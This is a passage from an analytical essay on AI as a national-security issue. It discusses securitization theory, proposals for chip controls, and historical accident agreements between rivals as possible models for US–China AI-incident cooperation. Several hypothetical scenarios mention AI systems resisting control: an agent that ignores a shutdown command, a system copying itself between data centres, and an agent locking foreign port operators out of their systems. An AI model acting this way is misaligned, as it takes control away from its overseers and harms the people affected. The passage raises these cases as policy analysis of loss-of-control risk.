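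The rest of their plan relies much less on exceptional measures. They want sellers of advanced AI chips to apply for licences that name the buyer and any planned transfers, and inspectors to check that the chips' locations match the records. Chips could also report their location and stop working if smuggled abroad. The US government already licenses exports, so most of this extends existing law, and subsidies for American chip factories would be normal industrial policy.

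Hendrycks and colleagues think ordinary politics provides no way to stop a rival government. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. This argument for threatening force is both the strongest and the most dangerous part of their case for treating AI as a national security issue.

### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that putting the nation first doesn't have to harm humanity, as Sears feared it would. Suppose a government worries that terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon and attack its citizens. It requires developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. The government does this to protect its own people, but the measures make it harder for the terrorists to attack anyone.

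Even a measure against a rival can bring this benefit. If the US government makes AI companies protect their model weights so that China can't copy them, it also keeps those weights from criminals. Governments may share an interest here too, because none of them wants private groups, or machines, to acquire the means of large-scale violence.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think that national action can lead to international agreement. A government can usually mobilize its own ministries more easily than it can persuade other governments to sign a treaty. They cite biological weapons, which states gave up for national security reasons before negotiating a ban. The United States ended its programme to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons, which they think made a biological attack less likely for everyone.

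America's decision to give up biological weapons is less reassuring than it looks, because it removed the danger only from American laboratories. That was worth doing, but the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States also had nuclear weapons as a substitute. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war has no such substitute and will find AI much harder to give up.

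Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recognize this limit. They expect national security measures to protect everyone when a government fears the technology itself, because cyberattacks, engineered diseases and loss of control threaten every country. When a government mainly fears losing to a rival, they expect it to endanger everyone by building military AI, taking fewer precautions and perhaps attacking a competitor's data centres. The outcome also depends on how large an advantage governments expect advanced AI to bring.

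Some useful rules, such as reporting requirements for developers, don't need a security label. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a system in which government registers, monitors and controls all AI above some level of capability would probably require securitization first. That is doubtful, because governments license every nuclear reactor and every new medicine without declaring an emergency. Such a system for AI would be exceptional if officials imposed it by decree or ran it in secret, but a legislature could also pass it after two years of debate.

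### When exceptional treatment would be just

Securitization theory was designed to explain how issues become security issues, not to judge whether they should. Rita Floyd, in *Symposium introduction* (2022), summarizes a theory that does judge. She adapts it from the just war tradition, which has tried for centuries to limit when and how people fight. She is mainly concerned with measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable because of the harm or violence involved. A government may begin to use them only if it meets five conditions:

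1. **Just reason.** There is a real existential threat, with a sufficiently high probability.
2. **Just referent.** Whatever the government protects deserves protection. Human beings always do, but a political order does only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. **Right intention.** Those who invoke the threat sincerely want to protect what they say they are protecting.
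4. **Proportionality.** The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and only protection from the threat counts as good.
5. **Chance of success.** Exceptional measures are more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.

Floyd's theory covers threats that people cause unintentionally, so an AI accident could qualify. The modest version of the accident framing might meet the condition of just reason, since a system that gives patients the wrong dose threatens their survival. But it would fail the condition of chance of success, because a product recall would work at least as well as emergency powers and do less harm.

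Absorption would have trouble meeting the criteria of right intention and proportionality. A government that sabotages a rival's laboratory to prevent a loss of control cannot count its own lead in AI as one of the benefits. It has to justify the attack solely by the accident it would prevent, and weigh that benefit against the risk of war between nuclear powers. It would also have to explain why it hasn't stopped similar work at home, and few governments could honestly meet all these requirements.

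The catastrophic version is harder to judge, because nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is or how likely it would have to be to give just reason for securitization. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists feared it might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at no more than three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments racing to develop AI would accept a risk of more than ten per cent. If Compton's limit is right for a danger to everyone, just reason might require only a tiny probability. But no one can calculate the probability for AI as the physicists did for the atmosphere.

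Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI Going Rogue?*, think the problem is more basic. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, and one divided history into the periods before and after machines become self-aware. According to Bareis and colleagues, nobody can prove or disprove such futures. People can only judge how plausible they are, which is not enough to meet Floyd's condition.

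However, the review gives more reason to doubt bad papers than to doubt the danger. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so they could not consider later evidence. They also included only peer-reviewed work, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. And some routes to a loss of control don't require a conscious machine. Hendrycks and colleagues describe armies and companies that hand over one decision after another to AI because their competitors do, until they can no longer manage without it. Governments can already look for signs that this is happening.

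In *When Is Securitization Morally Required* (2024), Floyd argues that a government may take exceptional measures before trying milder ones if the evidence suggests that the exceptional measures are the best option, but that it has a duty to take them only after ordinary measures have failed. She allows exceptions when it is too late to try diplomacy, such as during a missile attack. People who want emergency powers over AI often argue as if it were already too late for ordinary measures. But a government can see a missile on radar, whereas it would have to infer an approaching loss of control from test results that experts may interpret differently.

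Ian Loader, a criminologist who replied to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that officials would work through her conditions in a crisis. Weighing evidence takes time, and officials declare an emergency on the grounds that they have none. They may also deny that they are doing anything exceptional. The best answer to Loader is to do the weighing in advance. A legislature could decide now what evidence would justify shutting down a data centre, who could give the order and how many days it would last.

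The time limit would be important because Floyd requires governments to end exceptional measures once they have neutralized the threat, and preferably to announce that they have done so. With AI, they might never be able to neutralize the threat, because even after engineers fixed one dangerous system, other people would know how to build another.

### Who acts for humanity

Sears hoped to avoid the dangers of national security by protecting all of humanity. Hobson and Corry reply that someone still has to decide what protecting humanity means, and that whoever decides this has great power. Without a world government, the deciders would probably be states that are already powerful and what Hobson and Corry call "a global security elite".

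Their argument is partly historical. Empires used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to exclude people they called savages, and liberal states have justified wars as protecting human life. Speaking of humanity as a single potential victim also hides that some people do far more than others to create a danger, and some are far more exposed to it. With AI, a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, while most of the world has no say in how they do it.

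Under the chip controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, some chips would need regular permission from their supplier to keep working. If a hospital network in Kenya ran on such chips, and the supplier's government suspected someone of using them to train a forbidden model, that government could refuse permission and remotely stop the hospitals' computers. The government might be right about the model, but Kenyans would have had no vote on the rule and might have no court in which to challenge the decision.

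Hobson and Corry also question whether anyone can separate security from the state as easily as Sears supposed. Wæver built his theory on how governments had talked about security since the Second World War, in terms of sovereignty, survival and "us" and "them". Planners who apply the same logic to the whole planet may also adopt the secrecy and emergency powers that go with it. Combining security with risk could extend those powers further, because a government that treated every risk to humanity as a security matter would have a reason to intervene almost anywhere.

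None of this proves that existential security would be worse than the alternative. Kenyans would die in a global catastrophe too, and they have even less control over a race between the United States and China than they would have over an international agency. Hobson and Corry credit Sears with making explicit what others had taken for granted. Their argument is best read as a demand that any agency acting for humanity include the countries it controls and let them appeal.

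Treating AI as a security issue can also make cooperation with China harder. If American officials describe all progress in AI as a matter of national security, Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that the United States wants to hold back their whole economy. Much of the American reaction to DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, focused on its maker being Chinese. A government worried about misuse or loss of control had at least as much reason to worry that anyone could download the model. Rules about downloadable models would also apply to American companies, which would make them easier to propose to China.

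Hendrycks and colleagues do want governments to distinguish AI projects that could upset the balance of power from data centres that only run consumer services, and they recommend inspections to prevent attacks on the wrong facilities. But Chinese officials would hear about the inspections from people who were also preparing cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

### What catastrophic stories leave behind

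Bareis and colleagues worry about governments accepting a frightening story about the future. Lawmakers have limited time, and once they have built institutions to prevent a catastrophe, they may struggle to move money and attention elsewhere. Meanwhile, a handful of companies gain power over infrastructure that everyone needs, and police use AI against vulnerable groups. Bareis and colleagues would rather study how people build and use AI today, since any future catastrophe would have to grow out of these conditions. Their approach is close to what Corry calls riskification, though they would probably object to the comparison.

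Their evidence that governments have already locked in particular choices is thin, because their examples are all ordinary politics. The president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction in a 2023 speech. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shares the concern, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

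They also say that Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and the ties of investors such as Marc Andreessen to Vice President Vance, have helped make existential risk a central concern of American policy. That claim is hard to reconcile with Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety". A frightening story can influence policy, but people can use the same story to argue for opposite policies.

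### Leaving AI to the engineers

An issue can leave public argument altogether without emergency rule. This is depoliticization, and critics of securitization sometimes overlook it by writing as if democracy were the only alternative to emergency rule. Hansen saw this danger in making an issue purely technical. Suppose a standards committee decides how often an AI system that controls trains may fail. It meets in private, companies supply most of its members, and parliament adopts the standard without reading it. No one has declared an emergency or named an enemy, but passengers have had no say in how much danger they will face. Desecuritization would require consulting them or their representatives.

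The accident framing makes this mistake tempting because people generally expect engineers to prevent accidents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see a similar tendency in risk-based policy, where administrators turn extraordinary concerns into routine management. They also describe a struggle between scientists and politicians over who has the authority to decide what AI requires. Scientists can win that struggle with good reason, because they know more about the systems, and still decide questions that their knowledge doesn't answer.

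Hendrycks and colleagues provide a good argument against leaving everything to engineers. They distinguish technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" problems, which have unclear requirements and produce new difficulties with each attempted solution. Making a current model follow instructions is mostly a technical problem. Wicked problems include keeping control of many AI systems that are rapidly designing their successors, and deciding how much security a laboratory should accept if it slows down useful research. These problems require someone to choose between competing goods. The argument doesn't show that the choice belongs to national security officials, who may be no more open to public challenge than the engineers.

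Delegating decisions to experts need not depoliticize them if a legislature still decides what the technical limits are for and can change them when voters object. Loader thinks healthy democratic politics can also make securitization less likely. People who trust their institutions to manage a danger have less reason to support a leader who promises to sweep those institutions aside.

### What each side still has to show

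People who want AI to remain a security issue have to show not only that it is developing quickly, but also that a catastrophe could happen before a legislature had time to pass rules and see whether they worked. Critics have to say which test results or near misses would persuade them that ordinary procedure had become too slow. They cannot only call the danger speculative, because the accident could happen before anyone is certain of the danger.

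The critics' concern that exceptional powers will be abused has historical support, since governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended. Supporters would have to name the powers they want and explain who could end them. But a critic who rejects all exceptional powers must accept that a government should follow its usual procedures even while a dangerous system is copying itself from one data centre to another. Most people would want someone to be able to switch the system off before having to justify the decision.

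Whether ordinary regulation can control AI is the hardest of these questions to settle. One governor's veto of one bill, SB 1047, does not prove that ordinary politics cannot do it. By Floyd's standard, nobody has shown that the bill's rules would fail, because nobody has tried them. The critics have a harder problem abroad, since an American regulator cannot inspect a data centre in Shenzhen.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could carry out inspections. It would examine the code on site and, to protect secrets, report only whether the facility was training a forbidden model. They expect governments to accept inspections because the alternative would be sabotage. If Washington and Beijing accepted inspections without that threat, perhaps because each feared an accident in its own laboratories, it would be much harder to argue that controlling advanced AI requires the threat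 of force.

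## What earlier accidents did to politics between rivals

Rival governments have made agreements about accidents even while preparing to fight each other. The US and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent collisions. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the Soviet Union accepted a duty to warn other countries about nuclear accidents. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado to watch for false missile warnings. By contrast, the suggestion that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory led to more accusations between the United States and China.

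### Collisions at sea

From the mid-1960s, the Soviet navy sent ships into all the world's oceans, where they met the US Navy at close quarters. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares and blinded sailors with searchlights, while American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later ran the US Navy, called this "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". In May 1967, two Soviet destroyers hit the USS Walker on consecutive days. Gerald Ford, then a Republican leader in Congress, suggested that the government consider letting the navy shoot in such cases. The historian David Winkler describes these events in *Conflict and Cooperation* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1996).

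These collisions were accidents only in a limited sense, because the crews were deliberately harassing and trying to frighten each other. But neither government wanted a sailor's death to start a war.

The United States proposed talks on safety at sea in April 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Winkler considers several possible motives for the Soviet decision, including the prestige of dealing with the US Navy as an equal and worry about Soviet captains. A government worried about its own captains can want rules even if it doesn't trust its rival at all. A Soviet officer told an American delegate that his navy had put men in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships, and that some of them might lack the maturity or skill to handle them.

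According to Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, fear of escalation was probably the main reason Washington and Moscow wanted an agreement. How urgently they wanted one did not closely track the number of deaths. Earlier clashes in the air had killed more than 200 American airmen by one count, but they involved a few aircraft controlled by officers on the ground. A clash between ships could draw in others nearby before anyone in either capital could stop it.

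Naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention, as Smith recounts in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The agreement required crews to avoid collisions and not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Each navy would give notice of dangerous exercises, report incidents through naval attachés and meet the other once a year. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement did not limit ships or weapons.

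The agreement also let both sides go on spying. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, partly because keeping their distance would have made it harder to collect intelligence. In the White House memo *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Sonnenfeldt (1971) wanted the American position to protect "our operational and intelligence interests". An agreement that required either navy to give up its secrets would probably have failed.

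The annual meetings depended a good deal on who attended. Before the first one, in 1973, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. The Soviet delegation's luggage had gone missing on the way to Washington. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

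Both navies changed their behaviour. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said the Soviets had stopped practices the Americans complained about and American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Later that year the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested through the agreement, and the harassment stopped. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that the navies' own channel did more to change their conduct than ordinary diplomacy did.

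Judged by the four questions, collisions had moved a long way towards ordinary politics. The danger was to sailors and, if a collision escalated, to both nations. The rules named no enemy, naval officers handled complaints, and the measures were signals, notices and meetings. But the wider rivalry continued, and Lehman praised the agreement while building a fleet of almost 600 ships to fight the Soviet navy.

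### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. That evening the Soviet government announced the accident in a few sentences.

Western governments believed that Chernobyl was an accident, since the Soviet Union had plainly poisoned its own people first, but they doubted the Soviet account of how bad it was. President Reagan criticized the secrecy in a radio address on 4 May 1986. Ten days later Mikhail Gorbachev accused Western governments and media of an anti-Soviet campaign, but in the same speech proposed an international system of prompt warnings. The leaders of the largest Western economies had already called for something similar.

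The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that the Soviet Union had belonged to from the start, examined the Chernobyl disaster. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation under the chemist Valery Legasov spent hours explaining it to several hundred foreign experts in Vienna. The delegation was more open than most of the audience had expected, though it put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 an IAEA advisory group gave more weight to the reactor's design, including flaws that Soviet specialists had known about before the explosion.

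Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. If radiation from an accident might cross a border and endanger people there, the state responsible must promptly notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary under a separate article. The duty therefore applies mainly to accidents that neighbours could detect with their own instruments anyway, and it excludes weapons, the most secret part of nuclear technology.

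The convention also left out compensation, and no government took the Soviet Union to an international court over the fallout. The Soviet government could admit to a terrible accident without agreeing to pay farmers in Wales or Bavaria for the damage.

Outside the Soviet Union, the answers to the four questions about Chernobyl all pointed to ordinary politics. People in many countries were in danger, there was no enemy, nuclear engineers and regulators handled most of the response, and the result was a duty to share information. At home, the Soviet government took emergency measures over the same accident, sending in soldiers, moving more than 100,000 people and keeping much of what it knew secret.

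Relations between Washington and Moscow then improved quickly, and in December 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. At most, Chernobyl contributed by strengthening a policy Gorbachev already had. He had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the explosion, though he later said that the accident had changed how he thought about nuclear war.

### The Year 2000 watch

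Many older computers stored only the last two digits of a year and might read 2000 as 1900. The Pentagon worried that this fault could disrupt Russia's early-warning system, and that Russian officers might mistake the result for an American attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, computer faults had already caused false alerts in the United States in June 1980, and the government's emergency command plane taxied into position for take-off.

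Washington proposed that officers from both countries watch for missiles together over the New Year. Russia had agreed by February 1999, according to *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999). American officials were careful about how they described the danger. One told the press that the Y2K computer problem could not cause an accidental launch. SpaceDaily reported that the defence secretary, William Cohen, spoke instead of a computer error that might "create an end-of-the-year security incident", which is roughly what an arrangement for accidents is supposed to prevent.

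The plan nearly failed because of a political dispute over Kosovo. After NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, the Russian Defence Ministry announced that it was ending the cooperation, though the Pentagon continued its preparations, according to the Arms Control Association. In September the Russian defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, still linked the plan to wider talks that included Kosovo. He told Cohen that the dispute had thrown relations "way back", Energy Daily reported, and then signed the statement setting up the centre.

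The joint center opened at an air force base in Colorado. Each shift had three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). They had a secure telephone line to Moscow and watched warning data from the American system, so the Russians could take part without opening their own warning system to the Americans. Nineteen Russians were there over the New Year, despite the quarrel over Russia's war in Chechnya, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. There was no nuclear alarm when the date changed.

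This is the oddest case because the four questions have different answers for the centre and for the warning systems it was watching. The centre treated a false alarm as a shared danger with no enemy, and its measures were a room, some screens and a telephone. But both countries had warning systems only because each thought the other might attack, and soldiers handled the problem.

The temporary centre had been easy to accept partly because it would close in a few weeks. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow but never opened it. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* reported in 2004 that both countries still kept missiles on hair-trigger alert.

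### A laboratory in Wuhan

Some scientists think the virus behind COVID-19 passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan. Others think a researcher in the city may have caught it at work, which would mean the pandemic began with an accident. In a declassified summary of August 2021, the US intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin but agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon. They also judged that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak.

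In principle, the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory fits the accident framing. On this account nobody intended the harm, and everybody suffered from it, including China, but the hypothesis still became an accusation. President Trump said in April 2020 that he had seen evidence for a laboratory origin, and a week later he compared the pandemic to Pearl Harbor. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had already suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan.

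The political effect of calling a disaster an accident depended on who said it. The Soviet government called Chernobyl an accident to show that it had meant no harm. But when US officials said that COVID-19 came from an accident at a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government took this as a charge of negligence and concealment.

The question of where COVID-19 came from went first to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose member states asked it in May 2020 to look for the animal source of the virus. A team of Chinese and foreign scientists worked in Wuhan early in 2021. In their joint report, they called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general replied that the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough and had struggled to get raw data. In July 2021, China rejected a second phase that would have included audits of laboratories. By then President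 Biden had given the question to the US intelligence agencies, which can rarely show the public their evidence.

Investigators have not settled whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The CIA said in January 2025 that it now favoured a laboratory origin, but with low confidence. That June, a WHO advisory group said it could not rule out the hypothesis because China had not supplied the information the group had requested.

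Blame had also become a financial risk for both the accuser and the accused. Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in April 2020, and a month later China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley, citing unfair pricing. In 2025 an American judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri about $24 billion. That judgment concerned the hoarding of protective equipment, not a laboratory leak, but it suggests the legal claims that might follow if China admitted to one.

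The dispute produced no US–China arrangement on laboratory accidents. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States had announced that it was leaving the organization and stayed out. The answers to the four questions had moved towards national security, with each nation presenting itself as the other's victim and intelligence agencies heavily involved. But the tariffs, lawsuits and funding bans were mostly ordinary measures, so this was absorption without full securitization. The dispute worsened the rivalry but did not create it, since relations had been deteriorating for years before the pandemic.

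### Four conditions

The cases differ on four conditions that seem likely to decide whether rivals can treat an accident as a shared problem.

| | Incidents at sea | Chernobyl | Year 2000 centre | COVID-19 origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the rival check the cause? | Often, since both crews were present | The release yes, the cause only with Soviet help | Sensors could show whether a launch was real | Not without early samples and records from China |
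| Did disclosure expose secrets? | Few, because spying could continue | Some about reactors, few about weapons | Few, because the data were American | Possibly, about laboratories and officials' conduct |
| Did blame carry a price? | A complaint and a change of practice | Embarrassment, but no foreign compensation | None, as nothing had happened yet | Possible lawsuits, sanctions and humiliation |
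| Did working-level professionals run it? | Yes, naval officers | Largely, engineers and regulators | Yes, missile-warning officers | At first, then politicians and intelligence agencies |

The first two conditions are hard to separate, because if a rival can see the cause for itself, nobody has to open a secret building to prove it. The Swedish plant detected Chernobyl's fallout without Soviet permission, whereas no foreign instrument could show what had happened in a Wuhan laboratory in 2019.

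Chernobyl is the most instructive case on blame, because the accident was enormous and the Soviet government had concealed it. Governments could still agree partly because the convention covered future accidents, so they could promise to give warning of them without first agreeing on who was to blame for Chernobyl. In the COVID-19 dispute, governments kept returning to who was to blame.

However, a duty to give warning doesn't guarantee that a government will do so. International health rules already required China to report dangerous outbreaks quickly, yet other governments accused it of sharing too little information and sharing it too late. Such a duty works better when a government expects others to find out about the danger anyway.

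The team in Wuhan consisted of scientists, but they could not overcome the lack of data. Before the pandemic, American money had supported research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics later treated that cooperation as a scandal, and American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had to defend it before Congress. Technical contacts can keep an issue out of politics for a long time, but after a disaster the contacts themselves may come under suspicion.

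Politicians can interrupt even a successful arrangement. In 1985 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the social events at the annual naval talks to protest a Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany. The Soviets withdrew from that year's meeting. Weinberger had acted over the US Navy's objections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*.

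### Incidents, technologies and relationships

When people say that an accident agreement "worked", they may mean that rivals desecuritized any of three things: a type of incident, such as a collision between ships; the technology, so that neither treats the other's warships as a threat; or their whole relationship.

Almost all of these successes were limited. Rivals agreed to handle accidents routinely but still treated each other's weapons as threats. After the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet officers usually dealt with a scraped hull at their annual meeting, but Soviet missile cruisers remained targets. The United States and Russia would have handled a false alarm on New Year's Eve 1999 by telephone, but their missiles stayed on alert. Chernobyl came closest to producing a broader change, but the agreements that followed mainly covered civilian power stations, which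 governments already treated differently from bombs.

The American and Soviet participants in the naval talks wanted to keep collisions separate from their governments' other quarrels, and they largely succeeded. When the Americans arrived in Moscow for the 1980 talks, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they refused to attend lavish social events. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recalls that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

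Hansen calls that separation "stabilization." Its drawback is that rules that make it safer for two fleets to shadow each other also make it easier for them to keep doing so. A critic of the AI race could fairly say that an agreement on runaway agents would have the same effect, because governments that felt protected from the worst accidents would have less reason to slow down. The reply is that an accidental war would have been worse than a safer rivalry, and that nobody in 1972 was offering to scrap the fleets.

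There is some evidence that incident rules can spread. In 1989, 17 years after their Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which covered their armed forces in general. But the Cold War was already ending by then, and the improved relationship may have made the wider agreement possible rather than the reverse.

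### When one side wants the risk

Four chosen cases cannot show that these conditions cause success. All the arrangements that worked involved Moscow, and the failure involved Beijing, so the difference might lie in the governments, the period or the state of their relations. No one can test whether fewer ships would have collided after 1972 without the agreement. Redden and Saunders note that the number of incidents had already fallen sharply in late 1968 and 1969, before rising again. Sears's historical cases have a similar weakness, since ten attempts are also few and differ in many ways.

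A fifth case complicates the lesson of the first. The United States and China set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near China, the Chinese pilot died, and the two militaries suspended contact for more than a year. Further confrontations followed in 2002 and 2009.

Redden and Saunders think the existing rules were good enough and that China sometimes chose not to follow them. It wanted American surveillance ships and aircraft to stay away from its coast, and the risk of a collision was a way to discourage them. One Chinese officer told American officers that his side valued its people's safety but valued national security more. In the accident framing, nobody wants the accident, and that was presumably true here. But China did want the risk of one, so appeals to the safety of sailors and pilots had little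 effect.

By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union were both vulnerable by 1972, since each had ships and aircraft watching the other and could harass the other's. Redden and Saunders expected China's position to change as its navy operated further from home. This suggests that mutual vulnerability matters more than shared language.

An accident agreement can even sound hostile, because two governments that need special rules to avoid shooting at each other are acknowledging that they might. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* opposes copying the 1972 model, arguing in part that it was a Cold War instrument and that defining the US–China relationship in Cold War terms would harm both countries.

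### From ships to software

AI would do badly on the first condition in many cases. A damaged hull shows roughly where another ship struck it, and a Geiger counter works the same way in Sweden as in Ukraine. An AI agent may leave good records of its actions on the victim's computers, but those records don't show why it acted. To find out whether its makers had instructed it or it had pursued a goal in a way they never expected, investigators would want its training history, its instructions and perhaps the model itself. The developer could edit the logs before handing them over, and investigators might find it difficult to prove that a model supplied for testing was the one that failed.

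*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them found that countries could share simple nuclear safety technology fairly easily, but that sharing more complex technology required closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI seems more like the complex technology.

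Many of the studies propose monitoring chips because software is hard to inspect, while chips are physical and come from few suppliers. That might help with a treaty on how much computing power each country uses. It would help much less after an accident, since investigators could not learn from a list of the chips in a data centre why an AI agent had locked the operators of a foreign port out of their own system.

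Hatz also reports that the destruction of Hiroshima produced agreement about the dangers of nuclear weapons, and that governments have no such agreement about AI. This may matter less for ordinary incidents. In 1972, naval officers could agree that searchlights should not blind a helmsman without sharing a theory of nuclear war. Engineers who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction could likewise agree to report agents that ignore a shutdown command.

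The bigger difference is that private companies build most advanced AI. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, and both navies commanded their own ships, so the governments that signed the agreements could carry them out. A company whose agent damages a foreign port has to think about lawsuits, customers and trade secrets, and it may know much more about the failure than its own government does. An official who answers a call on a US–China channel for AI incidents may therefore have to consult the company's lawyers before responding.

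Lehman could promise to change how American pilots approached Soviet bombers because the pilots took orders from his navy. An American official who made a similar promise about a company's AI agents would need the company's consent or a law compelling it.

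## Whether American and Chinese audiences hear the same thing in "AI safety"

Any agreement between the United States and China on AI accidents would have an English text and a Chinese one. In the Chinese text, the word for "safety" would almost certainly be *anquan*, and the word for "security" would probably be the same. This is awkward for supporters of the accident framing, who want governments to see a failing AI system as a safety problem, like a cracked wing, rather than a security problem, like a spy.

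Securitization and desecuritization both need an audience that accepts them. The accident framing can calm the rivalry only if it persuades American and Chinese audiences of roughly the same thing.

### Seat belts and spies

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the words for seat belt and hard hat, and in the names of the UN Security Council and China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. Listeners can usually tell from context which meaning a speaker intends. This is harder with AI than with most subjects, because the same model can be a faulty product, a target for hackers and a rival's weapon.

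Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word *anquan*. In July 2026 Xi Jinping asked an AI conference in Shanghai how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English translation, *Full text* (Xi 2026), uses "security". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi 2026), translated by the AI model Claude and edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* similarly differ in how they name a Chinese standards document from September 2025.

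Chinese speakers can still distinguish safety from security when they want to. *Shigu* is an ordinary word for a road or factory accident, *shikong* means loss of control, and *guojia anquan* means national security. English does not always separate the two clearly either. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a Chinese newspaper could have kept using *anquan* for both "safety" and "security".

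The ambiguity might help negotiators. An American official could describe talks on AI *anquan* as engineering, a Chinese official could describe them at home as protecting the country, and both could sign sooner than if they had to agree on a definition. But the ambiguity would cause trouble from the first report under the agreement. The Americans might report an agent that ignored a shutdown command and receive a complaint about fake videos of Chinese leaders.

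### Counting a word's neighbours

Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang tried to measure such differences in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a preprint they submitted to a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They collected official US, EU and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They expected the same talk of threats to lead the EU to certify products, the United States to manage risks sector by sector, and China to maintain stability.

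They first joined phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. Then they moved a window 15 terms wide through the texts, one term at a time, and counted how often two terms fell inside it together. From these counts they calculated a score called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as they would by chance. A score of 1 means neither appears without the other, and −1 means they never appear together.

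In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was closest to the words for stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226), and rights and interests (0.225). In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health" (0.517). Guo and Zhang conclude that American officials treat safety as an engineering property, while in China *anquan* in practice means maintaining social order.

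If they are right, the accident framing could lose its meaning in translation. An American engineer might call an agent unsafe because it fails on unfamiliar data, and a Chinese official might think she means the agent could cause unrest.

The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. The counts behind 0.383 and 0.242 are almost equally one-sided, so the difference between the scores does not show that "robustness" is more closely tied to "safety" than stability is to *anquan*.

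| | "Robustness" near "safety" (US) | Stability near *anquan* (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Windows containing the neighbouring word | 15 | 135 |
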